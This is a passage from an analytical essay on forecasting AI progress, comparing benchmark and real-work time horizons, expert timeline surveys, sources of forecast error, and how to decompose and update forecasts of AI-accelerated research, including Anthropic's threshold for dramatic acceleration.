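AI systems have shorter time horizons on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work lags benchmarks by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would lengthen the lag.

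AI models are particularly weak at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which he wrote with Bommasani and Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. Their forecast is mostly about AI's effects, so it could be right even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

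A panel of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They forecast when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone and should come earlier. But the AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, so different definitions can't explain a disagreement of two decades. Some of the disagreement may be due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment.

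Wording does explain a lot in other surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when all human labour would be automated. The median answer was 2047 to the first question and 2116 to the second, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

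### Insight, parameters or measurement

The forecasts could have gone wrong because of an unforeseen insight, which should appear in the data as a sudden break. Forecasters could also have misjudged a quantity such as the slope of a trend. A misjudged slope should produce errors that all go in the same direction and grow over time. Or the measurements could be poor, in which case the answer should change with the choice of baseline or tests.

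Errors in benchmark forecasts probably came mainly from misjudging the slope of the trend. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low scores. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, and going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a rise of two points and expects two more will guess far too low. The faster trend seems to have started with a research insight, training models to reason at length, but forecasters didn't have to foresee it to do well in 2025 because its effects were already in the data.

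Mathematics is a less clear case. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new results. That gap can be measured too, but nobody had data on it until AI models began solving open problems in large numbers. Before then, forecasters could have given it a wider range but could not have estimated it well.

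Poor measurement is the first explanation to consider for the forecasters' error about AI's effect on research, because METR's range includes values at which they barely missed. If the main estimate is right, the most likely explanation is that forecasters misjudged a parameter, underestimating how much extra research labour a given gain in capability would provide. Davidson made his largest revision to the same parameter. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their own model but could not reach a firm conclusion. A single large insight at Anthropic is also possible, and signs of it would probably appear in the redacted estimates of progress in methods.

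Some people anticipated the general problem. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### How to state such a forecast

A forecast of the overall pace alone is hard to learn from, because very different causes can produce the same number. The earlier assumptions about labour and experiment compute give

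pace = 1 − s + s × L^w × K^(1−w)

where s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, L is labour uplift, K is experiment compute relative to its old trend, and w is the weight of labour. Let s and w both be 0.5. A labour uplift of 8 with experiment compute on its old trend gives a pace of 1.9. So does an uplift of 2 with four times as much experiment compute as the trend would have given. In the first case, AI is doing most of the work, and the pace could keep rising as models improve. In the second, the company has to keep buying chips far faster than before.

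A forecaster should therefore estimate each part separately. In this example with invented ranges, the middle values together give a pace of 1.9, and the last column shows what happens when only one of them changes:

| Part of the forecast | Low | Middle | High | Pace at low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | 2 | 5 | 12 | 1.4 and 2.6 |
| Experiment compute relative to its old trend | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.6 and 2.4 |
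| Weight of labour | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.6 and 2.1 |

The first two parts are inputs. The third is about bottlenecks, since a low weight means extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. A forecast of dates also needs an estimate of r, the returns to research, which determines whether the pace keeps rising. Feedback makes the dates so sensitive to r that a single value for it hides most of the forecaster's uncertainty. Once the outcome is known, separate estimates show which one was wrong. *AI 2027* got an overall grade of 65%, which would have been a poor guide to the quantity that mattered most nine months later.

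A forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive should give a wide distribution as well as a median. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI caused most of the acceleration. Her median wait is one year if it did and eight years if it didn't. With a constant hazard rate in each case, her combined median is early 2030, which isn't close to the median for either case. Her 80% interval runs from 4 months to 21 years. She gives a 25% chance of arrival within a year, which is more useful than the median to anyone who has to prepare.

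She should also say in advance what observation would change her mind, and choose one that somebody will actually make. In a post for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that Anthropic's models were making its staff four times as productive, which he thought very unlikely. Seven months later nobody could say whether productivity had risen that much. Anthropic's polls suggested a factor of 12, and OpenAI's survey suggested much less.

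Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Others follow from the disagreements about METR's report:

| Observation | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its experiment compute for each quarter since 2024 | Did AI labour or extra chips cause the acceleration? |
| Anthropic's researchers say how many colleagues they would give up to keep using AI at all | How large is the labour uplift? |
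| METR's staff find some AI-designed evaluations useful | Is AI's judgement catching up? |
| The acceleration for all developers rises from 1.4 towards 2 | Is Anthropic a special case? |

A forecaster should say how likely each observation is if her hypothesis is true and how likely it is if her hypothesis is false. The forecaster who gives 40% to AI having caused most of the acceleration might consider whether METR's staff will find at least a tenth of AI-designed evaluations useful by June 2027. She might give that a 70% chance if AI did cause most of the acceleration and a 30% chance if it didn't. If it happens, she should raise her 40% to 61%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 22%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, the two must average to her current 40%, so if she expects the next piece of news to shorten her timelines, she should have shortened them already.

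Anthropic's threshold shows how much detail such a commitment needs. Under the company's safety policy, in outline, AI has dramatically accelerated progress when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the definition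 of dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that definition. Even with a numerical threshold, people can still disagree about the index, the reference period and the cause, and Anthropic controls most of the evidence that could settle these questions.
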